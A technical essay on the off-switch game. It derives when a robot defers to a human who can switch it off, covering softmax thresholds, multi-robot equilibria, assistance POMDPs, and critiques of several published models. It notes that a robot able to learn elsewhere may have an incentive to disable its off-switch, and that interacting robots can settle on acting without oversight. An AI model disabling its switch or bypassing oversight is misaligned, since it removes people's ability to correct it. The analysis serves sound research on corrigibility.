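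### The exact threshold for a softmax human

For a normal belief and a softmax human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary between deferring and not deferring, but their formula for it contains averages that one has to compute numerically. Agrawal and colleagues found a simple exact version. If the belief has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

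At equality, the robot is indifferent between deferring and not deferring. A large σ favours deferring because the robot has more to learn, while a large β counts against deferring because the human makes more mistakes.

If μ = 1 and σ = 2, the robot gives the action a 31% chance of being harmful. With β = 1 the limit is 4/2 = 2. Since μ is below the limit, the robot defers and gains about 0.21, by numerical integration. With β = 3 the limit is 4/6 = 0.67, so the robot acts at once, and deferring would have lowered its expected payoff by about 0.13. The robot changes from deferring to acting at β = 2. If μ were −1, the limits would be the same, but the robot would switch itself off instead of acting. If μ is 0, the robot defers however large β is, because it has no reason to prefer acting to switching itself off.

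A softmax human is exactly as likely to block an action worth x as to allow one worth −x, so flipping the sign of every value leaves Δ unchanged, and the proof only needs to cover positive μ. Agrawal and colleagues then write Δ as an integral over all values of U_a and split the human's error probability into two factors. One combines with the normal density and shifts its centre from μ to μ − σ²/(2β). The other leaves an odd function, meaning that its value at −x is the negative of its value at x. If the shifted centre is at 0, the two halves of the integral cancel and Δ is 0. Δ is negative if the centre is above 0 and positive if it is below 0.

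Comparing the robot's odds of being right with the human's also shows why the threshold holds. If U_a is either x or −x, for some stake x > 0, the robot's normal belief gives odds of exp(2μx/σ²) to 1 that the action is good. The human knows which value is correct, and her odds of responding correctly are exp(x/β) to 1. Deferring is better when her odds are higher than the robot's. This is true at every x if 1/β is greater than 2μ/σ², which is the threshold rearranged. In the example with x = 2, the robot's odds are 2.7 to 1. The robot should defer to the β = 1 human, whose odds are 7.4 to 1, but not to the β = 3 human, whose odds are 1.9 to 1.

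The comparison is simple because both odds grow exponentially with the stakes, a result specific to combining a normal belief with a softmax policy. If the robot's belief gives extreme outcomes more weight than a normal distribution does, its odds can stop growing at high stakes while the softmax human's continue to grow, which makes deferring more attractive. If the human instead has the same error rate at all stakes, the robot's odds eventually overtake hers. The threshold formula no longer applies in these cases, though the four-step procedure still works.

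The robot can also have the wrong β. Suppose it assumes β = 1 in the example when the true value is 3. It defers, expecting 1.21, and the human gets about 0.87, whereas acting at once would have given her 1. If it assumes 3 when the true value is 1, it acts at once and she misses out on 0.21. Estimating β from people's behaviour therefore matters in practice as well as in theory.

A designer could make the robot defer more often by raising σ, so that the robot is less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Against the β = 3 human, any σ above about 2.45 would be enough. But if the right value is 2, the human loses 0.13 on average from the change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this trade-off in a variant where the robot first receives a noisy signal of U_a. The robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Raising its uncertainty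 further strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less valuable, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, while underconfidence makes it ineffective.

This analysis assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's response. If it could get information elsewhere, they warn, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act.

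### Several robots and one human

When there is more than one robot, the robots still play a game with each other even if the human is a chance move. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), by Edmund Dable-Heath, Boyko Vodenicharski and James Bishop, extended the off-switch game to two agents and included a case inspired by cybersecurity in which only the defending agent has to accept human oversight. Agrawal and colleagues' more general version uses the softmax rule to turn the human's responses into numbers in a payoff table, with an entry for every combination of the robots' choices.

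In their example, two robots each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager with β = 1 can stop either of them. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each robot is optimistic about its own campaign (a normal belief with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 1) and pessimistic about the other (mean −0.48). The table gives the expected payoff of robot 1, then robot 2:

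| | Robot 2 acts | Robot 2 defers | Robot 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Robot 1 defers | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Robot 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Alone, each robot would defer, since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. But if robot 2 defers, robot 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Robot 2's best reply is then to act too, and robot 1 still does better by acting. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is therefore for both robots to act, although each would expect about 0.4 if they both deferred.

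Robot 1 acts because deferring would let the manager run only campaign 2, which the robot expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign ensures that 40% of the budget goes somewhere it considers better. This is a common-payoff game in the sense that the robots receive the same payoff whatever happens. But they disagree about what that payoff is likely to be, and each keeps its own view while knowing the other's, which players with a common prior could not do.

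The single-robot threshold also predicts this result. Agrawal and colleagues show that when robot 2 acts, robot 1 should defer if and only if it would defer in a single-robot game where the value of acting is its *marginal contribution*, the difference its action makes to the joint value. Here the marginal contribution is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Robot 1's belief about its marginal contribution has mean 0.38 and variance 0.32, so the threshold is only 0.16, and robot 1 acts.

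If the joint value is the sum of the two separate values, each robot's marginal contribution doesn't depend on what the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case, if each robot would defer when alone, there is an equilibrium in which they all defer. If each strictly prefers to defer, this is the only pure-strategy equilibrium. This holds for any number of robots.

The result can fail if the value of the actions together differs even slightly from the sum of their separate values, even when the robots agree about everything. Suppose both robots expect each action to be worth 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1, and taking both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. With β = 1, each robot would defer if it were the only one. But if the other robot acts, the mean marginal contribution of acting is 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so both robots acting at once is also an equilibrium.

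It is less clear how common such failures would be. The advertising example was already close to the limit, and its decisive differences are a few hundredths. Agrawal and colleagues report failures for many other ways of combining values and call such failures "the norm", but their theorem proves only that failures exist. A modeller with several robots should at least check their marginal contributions before assuming that testing each robot alone is enough.

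### Assistance over many steps

The off-switch game has a single decision. An assistant that works with someone for longer also learns about her from what she does, and has to account for that when it plans. The mathematical framework for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which one decision-maker acts repeatedly in a world that changes with given probabilities, and can see only part of the world's current state.

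Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, show how to put the human into such a problem. Their examples include someone looking for a folder on a computer while the assistant tries to offer shortcuts. The human has a goal that the assistant can't see, and a fixed policy that gives the probability of each of her actions in every situation, for every possible goal. The policy "need not be optimal in any sense". The conversion has three parts:

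1. Her goal becomes a hidden part of the state. Chance selects it at the start and it stays the same throughout.
2. Her moves become part of how the world responds. After the assistant acts, the world changes, she acts according to her policy, and the world changes again. The model counts all of this as one transition.
3. Her moves are also evidence. The assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have done what she did, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

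When the human's policy is fixed, only the assistant has a decision to make. In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant share a payoff function that only the human knows at first. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) credits Shah et al. (2020) with showing that finding the assistant's best reply to a fixed human policy in such a game is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. The off-switch game is a very short example, with U_a as the hidden part of the state.

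Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their work differs from that of Fern and colleagues mainly in modelling the human "game-theoretically" and studying how changes in her policy matter. For any one policy, though, the robot solves the same kind of problem in both models.

Suppose the robot faces the same decision several times and learns from the human's answers. U_a is either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and doesn't change between decisions. The human has β = 1 and makes her mistakes independently each time. The robot defers on the first decision, and she allows the action. The probability that U_a is 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.88, which is also the probability that she will answer correctly next time. If the second decision is the last, acting and deferring are therefore both worth 1.52 and the robot is indifferent. After two approvals, the probability that U_a is 2 is 0.98. Acting is then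 worth 1.93 and deferring only 1.73, so the robot stops asking. With more decisions still to come, it might ask for longer, since her answers would also help it later. This assumes that her second approval is new evidence, which it wouldn't be if she had merely got used to saying yes.

The reduction makes the problem well defined, but solving it can still be very hard. Fern and colleagues prove that finding a good plan for the assistant is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method for it. This is true even if the human's and the assistant's actions have perfectly predictable effects, because the human's random policy can create enough uncertainty to make the problem hard. Fern and colleagues describe the cases in their proof as "quite pathological", since the human's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

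Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well this single-agent problem can be solved in practice. Their assistant helps build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They first held the human fixed, using a model trained to imitate people. With PPO, a standard learning method, the assistant built essentially none of the house, apparently because most of its early attempts were wrong and it learned to do nothing. With several adjustments, it built 7%. Their own method predicts the goal and the human's next actions separately, then uses those predictions to search for a good plan. An assistant using this method built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158. Solving the single-agent problem is therefore feasible at a fairly large scale, at least with a simulated human who behaves as the model assumes.

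The hidden part of the state can include more than the human's goal. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant also tracks the human's changing cognitive state and the limits on her thinking. It can therefore model a person who, for instance, misremembers what she saw earlier and acts on that false memory. But the assistant then has many more possibilities to consider, and standard planning and learning methods often work poorly with so many.

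### When a fixed policy loses nothing

The human in the off-switch game moves last and knows U_a, so her best choice does not depend on how often or why the robot defers. If she is rational, a modeller can therefore work out her policy first, hold it fixed, and then solve the robot's decision problem. This gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as a full game-theoretic analysis would.

It matters here that the human moves last and knows U_a. If she moves again later, she may want to choose her actions partly to teach the robot. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a result that in some optimal joint plan she consults only the current state and her goal. A policy of that form can therefore still be the right one, but which policy is right depends on how the robot will interpret her actions. If she doesn't know U_a, she may learn something about the action from the robot's asking, so her best response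 depends on when the robot chooses to ask.

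## Rebuilding the human as a rational player of unknown type

Wängberg and colleagues answer their own objection by moving chance to an earlier point in the game. A softmax human in effect tosses a weighted coin when the robot asks her. In their version, Nature tosses the coin before the robot moves, and the result determines the human's preferences. She then always chooses what is best by those preferences, which makes her a player in the standard sense.

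### Turning a mistake into a preference

The construction starts with a *p-rational* human, who picks the better of her two options with probability p and the worse one otherwise. If her utility function is u, the worse option under u is the better one under −u. A p-rational human therefore behaves exactly like a rational one who maximises u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. Wängberg and colleagues state this as a proposition with a short proof, and call the human who maximises −u *anti-rational*.

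The earlier softmax human with β = 2 allows an action worth 2 with probability 0.731. In the new version, Nature gives her the utility function u with probability 0.731 and −u with probability 0.269. The first type values the action at 2 and allows it. The second values it at −2 and switches the robot off. Deferring is still worth 1.46 to the robot, because it cannot observe the random draw in either version.

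Wängberg and colleagues call p-rationality a general model, arguing that any irrationality amounts to some probability of a suboptimal choice. This is right for a single choice between two options, as long as p can vary with U_a. But it assumes that the human has a ranking of the options. If a person's ranking changes with how the question is phrased, there is no fixed u for −u to reverse.

### Four subgames

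The full game runs as follows:

1. Nature draws U_a, the value of the action.
2. Nature draws the human's type, u or −u, with probabilities that may depend on U_a.
3. The robot, which has seen neither draw, acts, defers or switches itself off.
4. If the robot deferred, the human, who knows both draws, lets it act or presses the switch.

This uses the Harsanyi transformation twice, once for the value of the action and once for the human's type. Wängberg and colleagues then merge all the branches in which U_a has the same sign, which leaves four cases that they call subgames. They also shrink every payoff to 1, 0 or −1. A robot that is off is worth 0 to both parties, and if the action goes ahead the payoffs are these:

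| U_a | Human's type | Payoff to robot, human | Human's choice if asked | Best for a robot that knew the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | u | 1, 1 | Lets it act | Act or defer |
| Positive | −u | 1, −1 | Presses the switch | Act |
| Negative | u | −1, −1 | Presses the switch | Switch off or defer |
| Negative | −u | −1, 1 | Lets it act | Switch off |

When the human has type u, she and the robot receive the same payoff in every outcome. When she has type −u, their payoffs always add up to zero, so their interests conflict. Deferring is among the robot's best choices only in the two cases without conflict. But the robot doesn't know which of the four cases it is in, so it has to make one choice that does well on average over all of them.

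(In strict usage these four cases are not subgames, because a subgame has to begin at a point where the player to move knows what has happened so far. The human's own move does begin a proper subgame. She takes a best reply there, so a modeller can now call the solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium.)

### What the robot should do

To find the best choice on average, the robot has to put the sizes of the payoffs back. Write p⁺ for the probability that U_a is positive (or zero) and p⁻ for the probability that it is negative. Let e⁺ and e⁻ be the average values of U_a in those two cases, so that e⁻ is a negative number. Finally, let r⁺ and r⁻ be the chances that the human is right in each case. The robot's options are then worth:

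- acting: p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻
- deferring: p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻
- switching off: 0

The two terms for deferring cover the good actions and the bad ones that the human lets through.

The second term here differs from the one in the published theorem, where Wängberg and colleagues mistakenly print r⁻ instead of 1 − r⁻. Their proof has the correct version. The error is serious because the printed term would penalize the robot for every bad action the human correctly stops.

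Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good (p⁺ = 0.6), and the gain if it is good equals the loss if it is bad (e⁺ = 10, e⁻ = −10). Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human is right 90% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5, so the robot should defer. If she is right only 55% of the time, deferring is worth 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, so the robot should act on its own. The break-even point is 60%. Under the misprinted formula, deferring would be worth 2r, and the robot would gain nothing by deferring even to a human who never errs.

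The corollary that follows the theorem has a similar fault. It gives a condition for preferring acting to deferring, but both terms in the printed condition are negative or zero, so no robot could ever meet it. The correct condition is

p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0.

As with a fixed policy, the gains she blocks must outweigh the losses she prevents. The second line of the corollary's proof omits the term p⁺e⁺, and the proof reaches the right conclusion only because the third line includes it.

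In the example, the break-even point of 60% equals the robot's own chance of being right if it acts, but only because the stakes are equal. In general, let G = p⁺e⁺ be the expected gain from good actions and L = −p⁻e⁻ the expected loss from bad ones. If the human judges good and bad actions equally reliably, the robot should defer when her chance of being right is at least max(G, L)/(G + L). With G = 6 and L = 4, this threshold is 0.6. For the holiday booking discussed earlier, G is 2.1 and L is 0.6, so the owner would have to be right about 78% of the time.

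Keeping r⁺ and r⁻ separate matters when the stakes of good and bad actions differ. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0, the same as switching off. One supervisor approves every good action but also half of the bad ones. Another stops every bad action but also an eighth of the good ones. Both are wrong 10% of the time, but deferring to the first has an expected value of 2, and deferring to the second has one of 3.5. A supervisor's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to ask her.

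Rebuilding the human as a rational player of unknown type changes the human's status in the theory, but the robot's calculation is the same as for a fixed policy. Setting π to r⁺ for good actions and 1 − r⁻ for bad ones gives the same value for deferring, and therefore the same Δ, the gain from deferring over the robot's next best option.

### Whether five statistics are enough

Wängberg and colleagues describe p⁺, r⁺, r⁻, e⁺ and e⁻ as "sufficient and necessary" to analyse the game, and conclude that their result covers arbitrary beliefs and forms of irrationality. That would be a real advance on the original paper.

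The claim is false because the proof uses e⁺, the average value of *all* good actions, as the average value of the good actions that the human *lets through*. The two averages are equal only if her mistakes don't depend on how good the action is. The same goes for bad actions.

The difference can reverse the robot's decision, as a counterexample shows. The counterexample is an original calculation, not from the 2017 paper. In it, U_a is 1, 9 or −3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The human is right half the time when U_a is 1, and always right otherwise.

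| U_a | Probability | Chance she lets it act | Contribution to acting | Contribution to deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The robot should defer, but a robot that relied on the formula would act without asking. The five statistics are p⁺ = 0.8, e⁺ = 5, r⁺ = 0.75, e⁻ = −3 and r⁻ = 1, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 5 = 3.0 for deferring, which is less than the 3.4 for acting.

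A second human has the reverse weakness. She is always right when U_a is 1 but right only half the time when it is 9, perhaps because large decisions fluster her. All five statistics stay the same, so the formula still gives 3.0, but deferring to her is actually worth 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. The robot should defer to the first human and not the second, but it cannot tell them apart from the five statistics alone.

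Wängberg and colleagues make a mistake when they merge the branches. They justify the merger on the grounds that multiplying payoffs by a positive number never changes strategic play. This is true of the human, since a type-u human allows an action worth 1 just as she allows one worth 9. But the robot weighs the branches against each other, and merging the branches with U_a = 1 and U_a = 9 loses the information that the anti-rational type appears only when U_a = 1.

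The true value of deferring is the formula's value plus p⁺c⁺ + p⁻c⁻, where c⁺ and c⁻ are the covariances between the action's value, U_a, and the human's probability of allowing the action, computed separately for positive and negative U_a. In the first version of the counterexample, c⁺ is 1 and c⁻ is 0, so the correction is 0.8, which raises the value from 3.0 to 3.8.

For a softmax human both covariances are positive, because she becomes steadily more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The five-statistic formula therefore always undervalues deferring to her. With a normal belief of mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and β = 1.5, numerical integration gives a true value of about 1.09 for deferring, compared with 1 for acting. The formula gives about 0.93 for deferring, so here too it leads the robot to act when it should defer. Wängberg and colleagues present their theorem as a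 generalisation of the softmax analysis, but it gives the wrong value for the softmax human.

The formula is exact if the human's error rate is the same at all stakes, or if the robot considers only one possible good value and one possible bad one. The holiday example has only two such values, so the formula reproduces the earlier figures for every owner.

The robot doesn't need all five statistics either. In both values, p⁺ appears only multiplied by e⁺, and p⁻ only multiplied by e⁻, so where the formula is valid, the robot needs only the products G and L and the two error rates.

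Before the merger, the full tree can represent a softmax human or any other policy π, because Nature draws the type after drawing U_a and can use different odds for each value of U_a. A modeller who wants to keep the reconstruction can calculate the value of deferring directly as E[π(U_a)U_a].

### Whose wishes count

Calling the human rational raises a question about the robot's objective that did not arise when she was only making mistakes. If a human of type −u really prefers the outcomes that u ranks lowest, and the robot's purpose is to serve her, then the robot should maximise −u when she has that type.

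In Wängberg and colleagues' payoffs, the robot maximises u in all four cases, whatever the human's type. Their result depends on this choice. In the example with p⁺ = 0.6, stakes of ±10 and a human who is right 55% of the time, acting was worth 2 and deferring 1.5. If the robot instead counted each type's own payoffs as what is good for her, acting would be worth only 0.2 and deferring 5.1, since each type would always choose what she wants. By Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem about a rational human, deferring could then never be the worse choice.

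The model needs two utility functions for one person: u, which measures what is good for her, and a second that predicts what she will do. A textbook rational player has one function for both. When Wängberg and colleagues say that the robot and the human may have different ideas about what is good for her, they in effect treat the robot's idea as correct. That is reasonable if −u is only a way to model accidental mistakes. It would be much harder to defend if −u stood for a real preference, and no record of her choices in this game could show which it was.

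Treating the human as a rational player of unknown type also matters more when the robot can ask more than once. Suppose that it asks the same question three times and follows the majority, and that the human is right with probability 0.9. If her slips are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.972, and asking is worth 5.72, up from 5 with a single question. If Nature draws her type only once, she gives the same answer three times and asking is still worth 5. Representing independent slips would require Nature to redraw her wishes each time the robot asks. The 2017 game has only one round, so Wängberg and colleagues don't have to choose between independent slips and a fixed type.

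### The criticism of 2025

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, accept that the 2017 model is more rigorous but call its setting artificial. They find it "counterintuitive" to model a non-rational human as somebody who minimises utility.

For a single choice between two options, this objection is mostly about interpretation, since minimising utility and picking the wrong option are then the same act. With three options, it can change what the robot should do. Suppose the robot lets its owner choose among hotels worth 5, 4 and −20 to her, and she picks the best one 90% of the time. If her mistakes consist of taking the second-best hotel, asking her is worth 4.9 on average. If she maximises −u when mistaken, she takes the worst hotel, which most people who choose badly would not do, and asking is worth only 2.5. A robot that could book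 the second-best hotel itself, for a certain 4, should therefore ask in the first case but not in the second.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* extends the 2017 construction to two robots, so the human can face more than two options. Each robot can take one of two actions or ask the human to pick for it. If both ask, she chooses among four joint outcomes. In the model, she picks the best of the four if she is rational and the worst if she isn't. In one of the paper's examples, the outcomes are worth 3, 4, 1 and 2 to everyone. If the human is right 60% of the time, the expected value when both robots ask is 2.8. It would be 3.2 if her mistakes were spread evenly over the other three outcomes.

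For its calculations, the same paper treats the human as part of the environment rather than as a player, with a fixed strategy that Nature assigns at the start. As in the game with one robot, this loses nothing because the human moves last. The paper also reports a surprising result for one pair of games, in which the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict. Over part of the range, a robot becomes more willing to work under supervision as the human becomes less rational. The rule of thumb that robots ask worse supervisors less often can therefore fail when two robots are also responding to each other.

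Adding more types would answer the objection about hotels, but the assumption that the human is rational would then no longer rule anything out. If Nature can draw one type for each option, with a utility function that ranks that option first, the model can reproduce any behaviour, including any pattern of mistakes, because every choice maximises some type's utility function. The model's predictions would then depend entirely on the probabilities of the types, which the modeller would have to get from evidence about people, just as she would for a fixed policy π.

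Benavoli and colleagues' second criticism is that the robot learns nothing about what the human prefers. They want a model of an AI assistant to satisfy three principles: the robot's only aim is to fulfil human preferences, it is initially uncertain what these are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The 2017 robot satisfies the first two, at least if u is what the human prefers, but not the third. Its initial belief about U_a comes from outside the model, and the game ends as soon as the human answers, so the robot cannot use her answer for anything else.

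This is a fair description, but it also applies to the basic game of 2016, where a robot that defers uses the human's knowledge without learning anything for later. It is a reason to build a richer game, as Benavoli and colleagues do by letting the human state preferences before the robot moves, but it doesn't show that the 2017 model is wrong about the question it was built to address.

They also summarize that model inaccurately, writing that Nature decides with probability p_u whether the robot is uncertain. In the 2017 paper, the robot is uncertain throughout about the human's type and about U_a, and p_u⁺ (written p⁺ above) is the probability that the action is worth zero or more to the human.

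### Irrational types in economics

Economists had used a similar device 35 years earlier for a different purpose. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) wanted to explain why people in experiments cooperate when theory predicts that they won't.

In their game, two players, Row and Col, each repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, he gets more than 1, say 1.5, and the other gets less than 0, say −1. In the last round, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does. Reasoning backwards from there, as in the centipede game, rational players defect in every round and get nothing, however long the game is.

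Kreps and colleagues add a small probability, δ, that Row can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Col's previous move. Only Row knows whether he is limited in this way. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game, so rational players cooperate in nearly every round of a long enough game.

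The reason is that a rational Row gains by passing for the other type. Suppose δ = 0.1, Col has just cooperated, and n rounds remain. If Row defects now, he gets at most 1.5. But he also gives himself away, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, and from then on both defect and earn 0. If he cooperates, he loses at most 1 in this round and keeps his secret. Kreps and colleagues show that he can then expect at least 0.1(n − 2) − 4.5 from the remaining rounds, because it is worth Col's while to go on cooperating with somebody who may be playing tit-for-tat. Cooperating is therefore better whenever

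0.1(n − 2) − 5.5 > 1.5,

which is true if more than 72 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the rational Row behaves exactly like the irrational one for at least the first 928. Kreps and colleagues say that this limit is a loose one, so in practice cooperation should last longer.

Cooperation can survive even when Row is rational and Col knows it. If Row isn't sure that she knows, he will keep up the act in the hope of deceiving her, and she will pretend to be deceived because she gains from it too. Cooperation breaks down only when Row's rationality is *common* knowledge.

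A small chance of an odd type has much less effect in the off-switch game. With p⁺ = 0.6 and stakes of ±10, deferring to a human who is surely rational is worth 6. A 1% chance that she has type −u lowers this to 5.9. If she has type u, she chooses exactly as before, because she moves last and no later player can respond to what her choice reveals about her type. The 2017 model uses the types from this literature but omits the effect that made them interesting to economists, which is that the *rational* type changes her behaviour when others are unsure about her.

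Kreps and colleagues also anticipated the step from fixed behaviour to unusual payoffs, which Wängberg and colleagues make with −u. In a footnote, they offer a second version in which Row can use any strategy but has, with probability δ, payoffs that make tit-for-tat his best strategy. Their results still hold, though the proofs are somewhat harder, and they like this version because δ can then naturally be interpreted as Row's reputation.

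No set of payoffs for single rounds, added up over the game, makes a person play tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat depends on the previous round. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a milder alternative, in which a player might enjoy mutual cooperation enough not to want to defect against a cooperator. If only one player might have this preference, both still defect throughout. If both might have it, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so are outcomes in which cooperation never starts. Two kinds of slight irrationality, each with the same small probability, therefore lead to different predictions.

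Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in an experiment and reported that it appeared to predict play well. This supports considering tit-for-tat as a possible type in this particular game, but it doesn't justify choosing types freely in general. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed how strongly the predicted payoffs depend on that choice. They considered long but finite games in which the players are almost certainly rational. By varying only the kind of irrationality that remains possible, and keeping its probability as small as they liked, they could approximate any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can force on him. Patient players can sustain the same payoffs in a game that never ends.

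Fudenberg and Maskin still think the approach can be useful to people who are willing to choose among forms of irrationality, because they can argue for or against an equilibrium by how believable the type behind it is. By that test, −u is a poor model of a supervisor who will work with a robot for months. A person who wants the opposite of what is good for her, and pursues it without error, is harder to believe in than one who presses the wrong button one time in ten.

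## Treating the human's errors as random changes in her payoffs

An anti-rational human wants the opposite of what is good for her, but a much smaller change in her preferences can also make her press the switch. Suppose a holiday is worth 2 to her on average, but her feelings about it vary from day to day. On most days she wants the robot to book it. On some days she is tired of travelling and would rather stay at home, so she presses the switch. In a *random utility model*, a person like this always maximises her utility, but the utility has a random part.

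One model that treats the human's errors as random changes in her payoffs produces exactly the softmax probabilities. A modeller can therefore keep the rationality assumption without changing how the softmax human behaves.

### How random payoffs produce softmax choices

In this model, Nature adds a random amount, or *shock*, to the payoff of each option before the human chooses. Her payoff is U_a + ε₁ if she lets the robot act and ε₂ if she presses the switch, and she picks the option with the larger payoff. She knows both shocks and the robot knows neither.

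Suppose the shocks are independent and each follows a *Gumbel distribution* with scale β, which means that a shock falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/β)). (The curve looks like a bell with a longer tail on the right. Statisticians also call it the type I extreme value distribution.) Her probability of letting the robot act follows in four steps:

1. If the shock to acting is e, she lets the robot act when ε₂ is below U_a + e. This has probability exp(−exp(−(U_a + e)/β)).
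2. Write s for exp(−e/β) and k for exp(−U_a/β). The probability in step 1 becomes exp(−ks).
3. Because e follows a Gumbel distribution, s is a positive number with density exp(−s).
4. Averaging exp(−ks) over that density gives 1/(1 + k), which is 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)), the softmax formula.

With U_a = 2 and β = 2, she again lets the robot act with probability 0.731. Each shock has a standard deviation of about 2.6, and she presses the switch when the shock to pressing exceeds the shock to acting by more than 2.

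*Logit* (Train, 2003) credits this result to several people. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 without any shocks, by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) adds that Luce's axioms also require every option to have a positive probability. Jacob Marschak then showed that these axioms are consistent with utility maximisation, and A. A. J. Marley showed that extreme value shocks lead to the formula. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden showed the converse, that the formula implies shocks of this kind.

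We can't learn that much about the shocks from the off-switch game alone. The human has only two options, so her choice depends only on the difference between the shocks. Rodríguez notes that this difference follows a logistic distribution, so a single logistic shock to U_a would produce the same behaviour.

If the shocks are part of her payoffs, the human is a rational player whose type includes them. Nature draws her type at the start, as in the Harsanyi transformation, and she always plays a best response. The 2017 objection therefore no longer applies to her.

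Harsanyi used random payoffs in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973) to explain mixed strategies. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies gets a small private bonus for showing heads, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Each player shows heads when the bonus is positive and tails when it is negative. Neither chooses at random, but because the bonuses are private, each expects the other to show heads with probability one half. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, the game approaches ordinary matching pennies, and the players still show heads half the time. Harsanyi proved a similar result, which game theorists call *purification*, for almost all games.

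Explaining the human's errors in the off-switch game takes much larger shocks than Harsanyi's. His can be arbitrarily small, because players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between their options and a tiny bonus is enough to decide their choice. When U_a is 2, the human is far from indifferent. If β falls from 2 to 0.5, her probability of letting the robot act rises from 0.73 to 0.98, and it goes to 1 as the shocks vanish. To explain why she stops a good action about a quarter of the time, a modeller has to believe that her tastes vary by about as much as the action is worth.

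### Whose utility the robot serves

The shocks explain her behaviour, but what is good for her depends on whether they are real tastes or mistakes. If they are real tastes, she would have disliked the holiday on the days when she stops the robot. If they are mistakes, the holiday would have been worth 2 to her no matter how she felt when the robot asked.

Suppose the robot knows that U_a is 2 and β is 2. The following comparison is an original calculation.

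If the shocks are tastes, deferring gives her whichever option she prefers that day. On average this is worth

β × ln(1 + exp(U_a/β)) = 2 × ln(1 + e) = 2.63.

Acting at once is worth 2, since the shocks to the two options cancel out on average. The robot should defer, which is worth 0.63 more, because she can then refuse the holiday on the 27% of days when she would dislike it, by an average of 2.33.

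If the shocks are mistakes, deferring is worth only 0.731 × 2 = 1.46, and the robot should act at once. The human presses the switch equally often in both cases, but the robot should defer only if the shocks are real changes in her payoffs.

The example isn't a lucky choice of numbers. When the robot knows U_a and it isn't 0, deferring is strictly best at every β above zero if the shocks are tastes, and strictly worse than the best alternative if they are mistakes. Increasing β also has opposite effects on the value of deferring. With U_a = 2, so that acting is always worth 2:

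| β | Chance she lets it act | Deferring, if tastes | Deferring, if mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.63 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 4.57 | 1.20 |

A robot that doesn't know U_a faces the same problem. In an earlier example, its belief had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the human had a β of 3. Deferring was worth about 0.87, less than the 1 the robot expected from acting. If her shocks are tastes, deferring is worth about 2.8. The threshold for softmax humans then no longer applies, because she is maximising the utility that counts and is therefore rational, and a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human.

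Economists usually treat the shocks as tastes. Train splits a person's utility into a part the researcher knows, up to some parameters, and a part the researcher treats as random. The consumer acts on the random part, which is uncertain only to the researcher. Economists call the average value of the best option the logsum, and *The logsum as an evaluation measure* explains how they convert it into money to estimate what a set of alternatives is worth to people. The version in McFadden's *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications* (2017) also includes the average shock, which is 0.577 times β. This term adds the same amount to every option, so leaving it out doesn't affect the robot's choice.

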